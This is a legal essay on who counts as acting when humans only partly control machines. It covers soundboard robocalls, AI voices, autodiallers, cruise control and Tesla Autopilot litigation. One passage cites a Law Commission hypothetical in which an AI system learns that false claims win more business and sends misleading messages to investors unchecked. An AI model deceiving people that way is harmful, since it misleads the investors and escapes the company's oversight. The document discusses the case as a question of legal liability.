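# Who legally acted when a human only partly controls a machine

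## Who acted, what kind of act it was, and who answers for it

People now share control of many acts with machines. A driver watches while software steers, an official signs a letter that a program wrote, and a telephone agent speaks by playing recordings. When such an act breaks a rule or hurts someone, courts and regulators have to decide whose act it was, what kind of act it was, and who must pay or face punishment. How much control the human had often matters less to those decisions than one might expect.

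A soundboard is a program that gives a call-centre agent a button for each of many recorded clips, such as a greeting, a price or an apology. The agent listens to whoever picks up and chooses every clip that person hears, but in the United States this is still a prerecorded call. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans calls to homes and mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", apart from emergencies and some exemptions, unless the person called has agreed beforehand. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which applies the Act, decided in 2020 that an agent's selecting the clips "does not negate" the ban. The FCC relied on that decision in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which put AI-generated voices under the same ban because no person is speaking the words.

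Soundboards are one of four kinds of system that raise the problem. Remotely operated machines, such as robotaxis and delivery carts, take commands or advice from a worker who may be in another city. Car autopilots do much of the driving while a human supervises, and return control to the human when they reach their limits, which engineers call a handoff. AI systems also draft decisions about benefits, loans or job applications for a person to approve. A "human in the loop" is someone who gives input or approval before the machine's output takes effect.

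### Three questions in one

"Who did it?" can mean three things. Attribution means treating an act as that of a particular person, company or state. Classification means deciding which legal category the act falls in, such as "prerecorded call" or "automated decision". Liability is the legal duty to answer for an act or the harm it causes, and it can fall on someone who did not do the act.

The soundboard call seems paradoxical only if we confuse what kind of call it is with who made it. The FCC classifies it as prerecorded, but that doesn't settle who made the call. A different FCC rule addresses that by requiring every such message to begin by naming the business or individual responsible for initiating it. So a call can be prerecorded and still be entirely the act of a business and its staff.

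The answers differ more in a hypothetical case. Suppose a city requires a special permit for any vehicle that travels on the pavement with nobody aboard. A delivery company runs small, empty-seated carts on the pavement. The carts stop at each crossing until Priya, an employee watching by video from an office, releases them with a click. Priya sees that a crossing is clear and releases a cart. A badly made wheel motor jams, and the cart swerves and breaks a pedestrian's ankle.

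Priya sent the cart across, and so did the company, because companies act through the people who work for them. The act was operating an unoccupied vehicle, because the permit rule depends on whether anyone is aboard, and nobody was. The manufacturer may well have to answer for the ankle injury. It took no part in the afternoon's events, but many legal systems make manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products.

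If Priya had been looking at a phone and had released the cart into a pedestrian in plain view, Priya would have been careless and the company would probably have to answer for that, but the answer to the permit question would not change. If instead a colleague had been asleep on the cart, the company would have needed no permit, and the claim over the ankle would be the same. The classification therefore depends on whether someone is riding on the cart, even someone who controls nothing, and not on Priya's control of the crossing.

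### What a rule requires

Lawyers break a rule into elements, which are conditions that must all hold before the rule applies. A criminal offence usually has a conduct element, sometimes a consequence that the conduct must have caused, and often a state of mind. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives perjury as an example. The prosecution must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not believe it. For causing death by careless driving, the prosecution must prove that the careless driving caused the death.

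A human's involvement can supply one legal element without supplying the others. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that false claims win more business, and it sends them without anyone at the company reading them first. English law makes it a crime to induce people to enter certain investment agreements by knowingly or recklessly making false statements. But what the software "knew" is irrelevant, and a company generally has a guilty mind only if some relevant human being had one. The prosecution may be unable to identify anyone who knew the statements were false. It could still argue recklessness, but it would have to show that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and took that risk unreasonably.

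If someone whose knowledge legally counts as the company's reads each message in that process and lets a false one go out, that person supplies the missing element. This is true even if they wrote none of the message and spent only four seconds on it.

Civil claims also have elements. In negligence, the usual basis for claims over accidental harm between strangers, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of harm. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. Even if the robot had passed an enormous number of tests, its makers may struggle to argue that no one could have foreseen the injury. The exact mechanism need not be foreseeable, and it is easy to foresee that a robot sharing a floor with an infant might somehow hurt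 the child. The makers have a better defence if they took every reasonable precaution, because they then breached no duty and nobody is liable in negligence.

Under strict liability, an injured person need not prove that anyone was careless, but must still prove other things, such as that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Britain and other European countries introduced it for defective products in the 1980s, partly to place the cost on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. In the summer of 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers, finished a legal statement called *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce thinks strict liability for defective products probably matters only where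 AI is built into physical products, so it could cover a defective robot but probably not bad advice from a chatbot.

### Answering for someone else

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong because of their relationship, most often that of employer and employee. The employer need not have done anything wrong, but another person must have. The Taskforce concludes that an AI tool is not a person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

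If the delivery company replaces Priya with software, it no longer has an employee at the crossing whose carelessness it could answer for. An injured pedestrian would have to show that the company itself was careless, for instance in choosing or testing the software, or find another basis for the claim. One possible basis is a non-delegable duty, under which an organisation remains responsible for work it hands to others. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives the example of a National Health Service trust that could have to answer for a supplier's AI diagnostic tool.

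In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal, and what the agent does within that authority counts as the principal's act. If a collector sends a friend to bid for a painting at an auction and the friend wins, the collector has bought the painting. An "AI agent" is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking steps itself, such as sending messages or making purchases. The name does not determine whether the system is an agent in the legal sense. *AI and liability* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) describes the traditional position in English law, which bases liability on a person's own voluntary acts or on those of a human agent acting for that person. Software acting alone does not fit easily into either category.

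Courts can attribute a machine's output to someone without treating the machine as an agent. The Taskforce expects that a business with a chatbot on its website would usually count as the maker of the chatbot's statements, because the business presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf. Someone who passes on a text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its contents, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. No human chose the words in either case, but the cases differ in who the listener had reason to believe was vouching for them.

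All this is informed prediction, and the Taskforce's statement does not bind any court. Mishcon de Reya warns that significant questions will remain until English judges decide cases.

### Why nobody can sue the machine

A legal person is anything the law treats as a holder of rights and duties. It can own property, make contracts, sue, and be sued or prosecuted. It does not have to be human. Companies are legal persons, and the Law Commission notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand also have a form of legal personality. AI systems currently have none, so no one can sue or prosecute them. Any legal claim about what an AI system did has to be brought against a human or an organisation.

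Legislators could give AI systems legal personality, and the Law Commission gives reasons for and against doing so. Personality might fill gaps where no one is now liable, and it might encourage innovation by separating developers from the risk. But developers could also use the AI system to shield themselves from liability, and a system with no funds of its own cannot compensate anybody. For private claims, the lack of funds seems to me the practical objection, because a claimant who won would recover nothing, and any scheme to fund the system would require deciding which humans should pay. The Law Commission also points out that a gap in liability is not always a defect, since the law already leaves many harms uncompensated.

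Several American states have explicitly ruled out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. FastDemocracy's legislation-tracking page *HB 849* (2025) records that Tennessee followed in April 2026, excluding AI, software and every type of machine from the word "person" in its code. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review essay, objects that such laws contain no expiry date and no provision for scientific review, but he grants that they come from a simple worry that companies could shift liability onto their software.

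California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes the rule in almost the same words. Removing this defence does not by itself prove the claimant's case.

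### Control on paper and control in fact

Since the machine cannot answer for an act, responsibility has to be traced through the humans around it and how much they really control. Nominal control is a human role that exists on paper or as a click but has little or no effect on what happens. An official who approves four hundred drafted letters in an hour has nominal control. Meaningful human control is control by people who understand the system, can change the outcome and can fairly bear responsibility for it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, stress that a right to operate the system is not enough, because human choices must shape the result. If a doctor rejects an AI diagnosis, for example, the correction has to take effect. They also concede that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition. In practice, the two kinds of control are hard to separate, and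 people can slip from one to the other. The Law Commission describes automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too heavily compared with other sources of information. This bias can lead a careful reviewer to start approving outputs without properly checking them, even though the job description stays the same.

In the cases above, the legal answer does not consistently depend on whether a person's control is meaningful or nominal. The soundboard agent has a good deal of control over the conversation, but the call still counts as prerecorded.

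### The thesis

A better explanation, still to be tested against the cases, is that human input changes the legal answer only when it changes the feature the rule depends on. The rule on prerecorded calls depends on the voice, and a person who chooses which clip to play does not make the voice live. The same Act separately covers certain calls placed with an automatic dialling system. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, pointed out in 2019 that those calls are covered even if a live person then joins and talks, because that part of the Act depends on how the call was dialled.

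Liability for defamation depends on who published the words, and the Taskforce suggests that a person's review of AI output could help make someone the publisher. The amount of human input can also matter. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously.

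The thesis risks circularity, because anyone can look at a verdict, see whether the human mattered, and name the feature to suit. It has content only if one can first identify the feature from the rule's wording and purpose, and then ask whether the human changed it. That is not always easy. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which has its own robocall rule, concluded in 2009 that soundboard calls fell outside the rule because caller and listener could converse, then reversed themselves in 2016, as a federal court recounts in *Soundboard Assoc. v. FTC*. A ruling would count against the thesis if the feature was clear beforehand and the human left it unchanged, but the human's presence still changed the result.

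## Recorded voices and human button-pressers: soundboard calls

Soundboard calls are a useful first test of the thesis because courts have looked closely at what the human on the line did. In 2016 a home-security company, NorthStar Alarm Services, hired the telemarketer Yodel Technologies to find potential customers. According to *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services* (2019), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, a computer at Yodel dialled each number, detected whether a person had answered, and passed the connected call to an agent in India. The agent had a set of buttons and a script that gave the order in which to press them.

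Each button played a short audio file. In the first, a fictional security adviser called Amy (sometimes Joe or Billy) said hello and asked whether the person could hear. Later clips mentioned false alarms in the neighbourhood, brought up mass shootings and border security, asked whether the person owned the home, and described the alarm system the person had "prequalified" for. Yodel then either transferred the call to NorthStar or left NorthStar to ring the person back.

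Soundboard software usually lets the agent interrupt the recording and speak. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Wilkins (2018) explained that it also lets one agent run several calls at once. The industry argues that recordings never garble a legally required disclosure, and that the software lets call centres employ people whose accent or disability would make them hard to understand by phone.

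### The Federal Trade Commission's two answers

In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its Telemarketing Sales Rule to ban sales calls that deliver "a prerecorded message" unless the person called has agreed in writing. Shortly before the ban took effect in September 2009, the soundboard company Call Assistant asked FTC staff whether it applied to soundboard calls. The company said its agents heard everything the other person said, decided every reply, and could interrupt a recording at any moment.

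On those facts, the staff answered that the ban did not apply. Wilkins quotes their reasoning that ordinary robocalls lack "a live agent who controls the content and continuity of what is said", and so turn the telephone into a one-way device for advertising. The agent's control therefore decided the classification in 2009.

People then complained that the recordings did not answer their questions, that no human came on the line when they asked for one, and that some calls ended when they asked any question. The staff also found agents holding separate conversations with several people at once. At a meeting in February 2016, trade representatives acknowledged that this was common. One told the staff that no call centre would use soundboard if each agent could handle only one call at a time, because the software made business sense only if it raised the number of calls.

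In November 2016 the staff reversed their position and gave two reasons. First, they had thought of soundboard as a stand-in for the agent's own voice, but nobody can hold several separate conversations at once with their own voice. Second, soundboard calls deliver prerecorded messages, which is the wording the rule uses.

The staff considered allowing soundboard calls if each agent handled only one call at a time, but rejected that option, in passages quoted by Saunders (2019), in *Comments of National Consumer Law Center*. An agent handling a single call could still press a button to play a sales pitch, ask the listener to say yes or press 1, and transfer anyone who did. The staff wrote that it "makes little difference" to the person called whether a human or a computer delivers the recording. They did not extend the ban to political, survey and purely informational calls, or to recordings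 played to people who had called the company themselves.

The Soundboard Association, a trade group, sued, and in *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017) the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the FTC. It treated the 2016 letter as an explanation of an existing rule, and an agency may issue such explanations without public consultation. A year later the appeals court threw out that judgment and dismissed the case because the letter gave only the staff's opinion. The Commission itself was free to disagree, so there was no final decision for a court to review. Judge Patricia Millett dissented. She thought that the letter forced companies to close or risk heavy penalties, and that they had no real prospect of getting the Commissioners to consider the question.

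Neither court decided whether the staff had read the rule correctly. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019) points out that the Association never alleged a misreading; its complaints concerned procedure and free speech. The Supreme Court declined to take the case. The FTC (2018) had already told marketers that its staff would keep treating soundboard calls as robocalls.

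### *Braver v. NorthStar*

A court did address the question under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which bans calls to homes that use a recorded voice "to deliver a message". Yodel called Robert Braver at home on 26 August 2016. Braver had never dealt with NorthStar. His number was on a marketing list Yodel had bought.

Braver asked what company was calling, and the agent played a clip asking whether he was a US citizen. He said yes and asked again what company it was. The next clip asked whether his home had at least two bedrooms. Later he asked several times what about his neighbourhood was causing false alarms. The recorded voice said "That's fine" and asked whether he had a security system.

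He sued on behalf of everyone Yodel had called for NorthStar in this way. His expert started with 78 million call records and removed every call in which a recording might not have played, which left 252,765 calls to 239,630 people. Removing those calls let the judge decide all the claims together without asking how well each conversation had gone. The Act allows $500 for each unlawful call, so the claim could come to about $126 million.

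Yodel and NorthStar conceded that Yodel had started the calls, that the calls were telemarketing, and that nobody had consented beforehand. They argued that the calls did not deliver "a message", because a soundboard call consists of many short messages. The judge disagreed, because in ordinary English "a" can cover more than one. For example, if someone asks whether there was a thunderstorm yesterday, the answer is yes even if there were two.

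Their more serious argument was that phrases such as "initiate any telephone call" and "deliver a message" imply that no human takes part in delivering the message. They cited a 1991 Senate report's complaint that automated calls can respond only in preprogrammed ways and do not let the caller feel the called person's frustration. The judge answered that the Act "says nothing about any requirement that there be no human interaction". Because the Act's words were clear, the court had no reason to use the legislative history to narrow them.

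The defendants also predicted absurd results. They asked whether every clip would have to start with the company's name, since a recorded message must begin by identifying the caller, whether hold music would make a live sales call illegal, and whether a disabled person who speaks through a voice generator could no longer sell by phone. The judge gave Congress some latitude over its wording and found the other examples too remote from the case. That is a fair way to decide a lawsuit, but it leaves open whether the disabled person could make sales calls, because the Act also covers "artificial" voices and, read literally, that includes a generated voice.

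NorthStar's liability for the calls depended heavily on its control over Yodel, even though the agents' control over the clips had made no difference to how the calls were classified. Nobody disputed that Yodel was responsible for what the agents in India did. NorthStar had placed none of the calls, but the judge held it vicariously liable because Yodel was its agent in the legal sense. NorthStar had reviewed a sample script before telling Yodel to begin, supplied the postal codes to target, and told Yodel when to pause and when to send more leads. Yodel had assured NorthStar that the calls were lawful, but this did not relieve NorthStar of liability.

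Yodel asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the decision outlawed every use of soundboard software. In a later order in *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services*, the judge said that it did not. Yodel had evidence that its agents listened to one call at a time and that some held much more responsive conversations than the one with Braver. The judge corrected a footnote implying that soundboard agents can never respond sensibly, but did not change the result, because every call in the class had opened with a recording that the person had not agreed to hear. Playing that recording broke the Act, however skilfully the agent chose the later clips.

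The order also discussed *Moser v. FCC* (1995), in which another federal appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge to the ban. That court had relied on the fact that the ban still allowed other ways of reaching people, including recordings introduced by a live speaker. Yodel said its agents introduced recordings in this way. The judge replied that the operator was "(obviously) alive" when pressing the button, but that no live operator had introduced the message. Yodel would have had a much better argument if its agents had opened the calls by speaking.

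### The Federal Communications Commission follows

During the lawsuit, both companies asked the FCC for help. Yodel described its calls as clips "specifically selected and presented by a human operator in real-time", according to the National Law Review, and argued that the Act covered only messages recorded from start to finish. It also asked the FCC to excuse its past calls if the agency disagreed.

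The FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau refused both companies' requests on 18 December 2020, ruling that the ban applies even when a live agent selects the clips. Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021) notes that the Bureau discussed only calls to homes, but that the ban on calls to mobile phones uses the same words.

The full Commission adopted the Bureau's reasoning in its 2024 ruling on AI voices, which also treats an AI system that plays stored recordings as using a "prerecorded" voice. It added that the Act has no exemption for technology said to offer the equivalent of a live agent. Under this rule, Yodel's calls would have stayed in the same category if an AI system had replaced its agents and chosen from the same clips.

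### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning that Braver and the FCC have in common is short:

1. The ban applies to calls that use a recorded voice to deliver a message without consent.
2. When a person chooses which recording to play, the voice is still recorded.
3. So a person's choosing the recordings does not take a call outside the ban.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and premise 2 is hard to deny. Yodel's agents could change what Amy said next, but Amy was still not a person speaking live. The dispute is over premise 1, specifically whether the ban is really about recorded voices.

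The industry says that a soundboard call is not a prerecorded call. The Soundboard Association's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2018) points out that the FTC's rule never defines "prerecorded message". When the FTC wrote the rule, it described the calls it was targeting as one-sided by nature and compared them to turning the telephone into a radio. In a soundboard call, the Association argues, a person listens and decides what to say, as they would when reading aloud from a script. If the harm is being talked at by a machine that cannot listen, an interactive call does not cause it, and the ban has no reason to apply.

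This reading is respectable, since FTC staff held it for seven years and the Senate report gives it some support, but it depends on a narrow view of the harm. When the FTC adopted its ban, it said that the mere ringing of the telephone may be disruptive, which happens before anyone can interact. It also said that a reasonable consumer would find *interactive* prerecorded sales messages abusive. Recordings are a nuisance partly because they let a few people make an enormous number of calls, and the trade representative's remark in 2016 suggests that this was also soundboard's commercial appeal.

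Saunders argues that a recorded call cannot escape the Act just because it is interactive. FCC rules require recorded sales calls to include an interactive way to opt out, by voice or by pressing a key, so every company that obeyed the rule would otherwise be exempt from the Act. This refutes the claim that any interaction is enough, but it is less effective against a company whose agents hold real conversations, since pressing a key to stop future calls is very different from talking to someone.

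Suppose an agent takes one call at a time, listens, answers every question with a suitable clip and speaks in person when no clip fits. Much of the harm is gone, though the call is still uninvited. The ban still covers this call. That is a reason to think the ban is too broad, and perhaps a reason for an exemption, which the Act allows the FCC to grant for some calls to homes, but it does little to show that the voice was live. A ban on bad conversations would also be very hard to enforce, because someone would have had to listen to each of the 252,765 calls and judge it, whereas anyone can tell whether a call opened with a recording.

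The FTC's change of mind is still awkward for the thesis. The rule's wording was the same in 2009 and 2016. In 2009 the staff took the rule to be about conversation, so the agent's control was decisive. By 2016 they took it to be about recordings, and an agent's full attention to a single call no longer helped. The thesis correctly predicts the answer under each reading, but it provides no way to determine which reading is right. The judge in Braver had an independent way to choose between them, by starting with the rule's words and stopping there if they were clear.

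### Where one click is enough

A human click has mattered more under the Act's separate rule on automatic dialling systems, or autodiallers. In *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a system in which software showed a telephone number to a "clicker agent", who clicked to place the call. The software then dialled the number and connected anyone who answered to a salesperson. The court held that the system was not an autodialler, partly because an employee's choice started every call.

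The autodialler rule concerns how a call is dialled, not how much a human controls it. A clicker agent speaks to nobody and has far less influence over the conversation than Yodel's agents had, so the clicker's calls would be the more automated if the law went by the amount of human control. But nothing was dialled until the clicker clicked. Yodel's agents joined after a computer had already dialled, and the rule Yodel broke concerned the voice used on the call.

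Under *Glasser*, the click counts even if the clicker never turns down a number, in which case the control may be only nominal. A company can exploit this by hiring someone to click all day and changing nothing else. Clicks matter less since *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a system is an autodialler only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. A system that merely works through a stored list of customers therefore usually falls outside the rule whether or not anyone clicks. The Court also remarked that all devices need some human intervention, and it declined to read the Act as requiring judges to decide how much automation is too much. Clicks can still decide a case, as in *Wofford* (2026), where one human click again took a system outside the rule.

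In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), a case about guns, the Supreme Court faced a similar question. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. Recoil drives the rifle back, away from the finger, and the push brings the trigger onto the finger again. This way, the rifle can fire hundreds of rounds a minute.

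The Court held, by six votes to three, that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, because the trigger has to function again for every shot. The majority added that even if a single function of the trigger fired all the shots, the rifle would not fire "automatically", because the shooter must keep pushing it forward. The dissenters replied that the shooter pulls the trigger once and then maintains steady pressure, much like someone who holds down the trigger of an ordinary machine gun. The majority distinguished the two because it considered holding down a trigger part of using it, and pushing the rifle forward an additional human effort.

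The push does not involve choosing each shot, just as a clicker's click does not involve choosing what to say. Both matter because the word "automatic" makes the human's contribution part of the definition, as "solely" does in some laws on automated decisions. "Prerecorded", by contrast, describes a sound, which is the same whoever plays it.

In both the bump stock and soundboard cases, the judges followed what they took to be the plain words of the law, even where its purpose pointed the other way. A rifle with a bump stock is dangerous in much the same way as a machine gun, but the majority in *Cargill* found that it did not fit the definition of one. A well-run soundboard call may do little harm, but it does fit the definition that applies to it. It would therefore be too cynical to think that courts start with the result they want and then decide whether the human counts. The three dissenters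 in *Cargill*, however, read the same words differently.

### Live openings and AI callers

The FCC's rulings carry less weight than they used to. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over unwanted faxes, the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts hearing private lawsuits do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. They must interpret it themselves and give the agency's view appropriate respect. A judge could therefore disagree with the FCC about soundboard calls or AI voices. This may change little for soundboard calls, since the judge in *Braver* relied on the words of the Act and reached the same answer more than a year before the FCC did.

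*Howard v. Republican National Committee*, a case about a political text message with a video attached, could change more. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that the ban on recorded voices covers only calls that begin with a recording. Yodel's calls would still be illegal under this reading, because they all opened with a recorded character such as Amy. But a call appears to fall outside the ban in those states if an agent says hello in person and explains the call before playing any clips. Selecting the clips carefully would not have that effect.

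The company might still violate the FTC's rule, which covers any sales call that "delivers a prerecorded message". That wording doesn't require the recording to come first. The same call, with the same human involvement, could therefore be lawful under the Act but unlawful under the FTC's rule.

Most sales calls by AI voice agents would remain within the Act even on the Ninth Circuit's reading, since the first voice the person hears is artificial. The FCC's view that AI speech counts as "artificial" has some support from *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), where the Ninth Circuit described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding one that originates from AI, although that case was about text messages and did not depend on the point. If a human employee opens the call and then hands it over to the AI system, the company can argue from *Howard* that the ban does not apply. If the employee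 listens silently while the AI system talks, ready to correct it or take over, the company has no such argument, even though this employee may have much more control over what the customer hears.

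## Driver assistance and handoffs: who is driving

A driver supervising an autopilot is much like the employee who listens silently to an AI sales call, ready to step in but mostly doing nothing. On the road, though, being there to supervise is usually enough to make that person legally the driver, even while software steers and controls the speed.

"Driving" and "operating" are legal terms whose meaning varies between laws. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2502* (2026), an analysis of a drunk driving bill, driving in California means deliberately making a vehicle move, even slightly or with the engine off. A drunk passenger who grabs the steering wheel can be guilty of drunk driving. Operating a vehicle, or being in "actual physical control" of it, is legally distinct from driving it. For autonomous vehicles, California defines the operator as the person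 in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the technology on. Someone can therefore be the operator without steering or braking.

In 2018 a Tesla driver passed out on San Francisco's Bay Bridge with more than twice the legal limit of alcohol, and after waking told the highway patrol that this wasn't drunk driving because the car was "on autopilot". The committee thought that anyone in the driver's seat who intentionally makes the car move is probably driving it. It thought it would be much harder to convict a drunk person who sits in the back of a fully autonomous car and never touches a control. AB 2502 would specify in the drunk-driving laws that deliberately moving a partly automated car counts as driving it.

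### The cruise-control defence

Drivers using cruise control were the first to argue in court that the machine was driving. In *State v. Packin* (1969), the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division considered the case of Milton Packin, whom police radar had clocked at 69 miles per hour in a 50 zone. Packin said that he had had the cruise control repaired that morning and had set it to 50, but that the car "took off" while he wasn't looking at the speedometer. He argued that the device was driving, not him, and that in any case he had meant to obey the limit.

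The court rejected both arguments. It held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it, and is just as responsible if the device fails to do something the law requires of the motorist. Packin's intent was irrelevant because the speeding offence did not require it. Packin had also relied on *State v. Kremer*, a Minnesota case in which a driver escaped conviction for running a flashing red light because the brakes had failed without warning. The New Jersey judges replied that Packin, unlike the Minnesota driver, could have corrected the fault, simply by touching the brake.

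This leaves it unclear whether Packin was responsible because he chose to rely on the device or because he could have overridden it. The Court of Appeals of Kansas put more weight on the choice in a later case, *State v. Baker* (1977). Keith Baker had driven at 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. He offered to prove that his cruise control had stuck while accelerating, and that he had pressed the "off" and "coast" buttons and tapped the brakes, without immediate success. He accepted that the state did not have to prove a guilty mind, but argued that it did have to prove a voluntary act, and that his speeding was not one.

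The trial judge refused to hear this evidence, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that brakes and a throttle are essential to a car, so their unexpected failure differs from the failure of a device that the driver has voluntarily given partial control. The court found that Baker had caused the speeding by switching on the cruise control. It also rejected his claim that he was not the "driver" because he had lost actual physical control.

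The court did recognise a defence for drivers who speed because of something unforeseen that they did not cause and could not prevent. By his own account, Baker came close to meeting that test. But the court said that he had, or should have had, absolute control over the device, and noted that he had apparently managed to stop when the police told him to.

The distinction between essential parts and optional devices is not very convincing, because drivers also choose to rely on their brakes when they choose to drive. Courts have also disagreed about essential parts. In cases that the Kansas court reviewed, a Connecticut court excused a speeding driver whose throttle spring had broken, while Ohio's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a bus driver whose brakes had failed without warning, even though someone else was responsible for maintaining them. A better reason for the result in *Baker*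 is that people who switch on an optional device for their own convenience can fairly be expected to watch and correct it. That reason does not hold if the device leaves them no time to do so.

*Packin* also limits the motorist's responsibility to functions that "under the law he is required to perform". If legislators stop requiring a person to watch the road while a machine drives, someone who leaves that job to the machine breaches no duty.

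Relying on a machine can also be careless in itself. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio heard claims over an army fighter that had hit a small private plane over Ohio two years earlier, killing both people in it. The fighter was flying at 220 miles per hour "under robot control". Its pilot said he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals, in which the fighter covered nearly a mile. He learned that he had hit another aircraft only when he got back to base. The judge held that those in charge of a plane under robot control must still keep a constant lookout, and ordered the government to pay the families. This is a stricter inquiry than the one in *Packin*, because the families had to show that the crew had been negligent.

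### Supervising the car and standing by

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. Levels 2 and 3 matter most for handoffs. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the human must watch the road and respond to hazards. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the human need not watch the road but must be ready to take over on request. From Level 4 upward, the system handles problems without human help.

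Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so strictly speaking the human is still driving while it is on, and there is no handoff when it switches off. The person has to resume steering but was already supposed to be watching the road. A Level 3 system does hand back the whole task of driving, to a person who may have been looking elsewhere, as the manufacturer allows.

Driver-assistance software sometimes switches off just before a crash. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, reported on sixteen crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had aborted less than a second before impact. Switching off this late would be a poor way for Tesla to shift legal blame to the driver, though some people suspect that is the purpose. Under the reasoning in *Packin*, the human was the driver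 all along, so the disengagement does not change who was driving. It also does not excuse the manufacturer, because a court can still ask whether the system should have warned the driver or braked earlier.

Disengagement does affect crash statistics, because counting only crashes in which the software was on at the moment of impact would miss many that it had helped to cause. NHTSA therefore requires companies to report certain serious crashes if the automation was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule also covers crashes in which the driver saw the danger and took the wheel, which turns off many systems. A report under this rule classifies the crash for data collection and implies nothing about who was driving or at fault. Tesla has used a shorter window of five seconds in its own safety figures.

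### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The mostly undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that type of road, but McGee overrode the speed control by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 while the car kept steering. About a minute before the car crashed, the dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake.

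McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 45 metres from the Tahoe. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing next to it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

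McGee's testimony helped both sides. He said he had known that he, not the car, was responsible for noticing stop signs and driving safely. He also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. These beliefs are compatible, because a driver can accept responsibility for safety and still expect the car to brake if they miss something.

The claims against Tesla concerned the system's design and warnings. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and that its name suggests the driver is not in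 control.

The plaintiffs' weakest point was causation. Their experts admitted that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. One expert, Mary Cummings, thought a later software change would "probably" have prevented the crash, because Tesla would already have suspended McGee from using the system. McGee's history of lockouts gives her opinion some support.

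In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm to Angulo and to Benavides Leon's parents at $129 million, according to *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict*, an account by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

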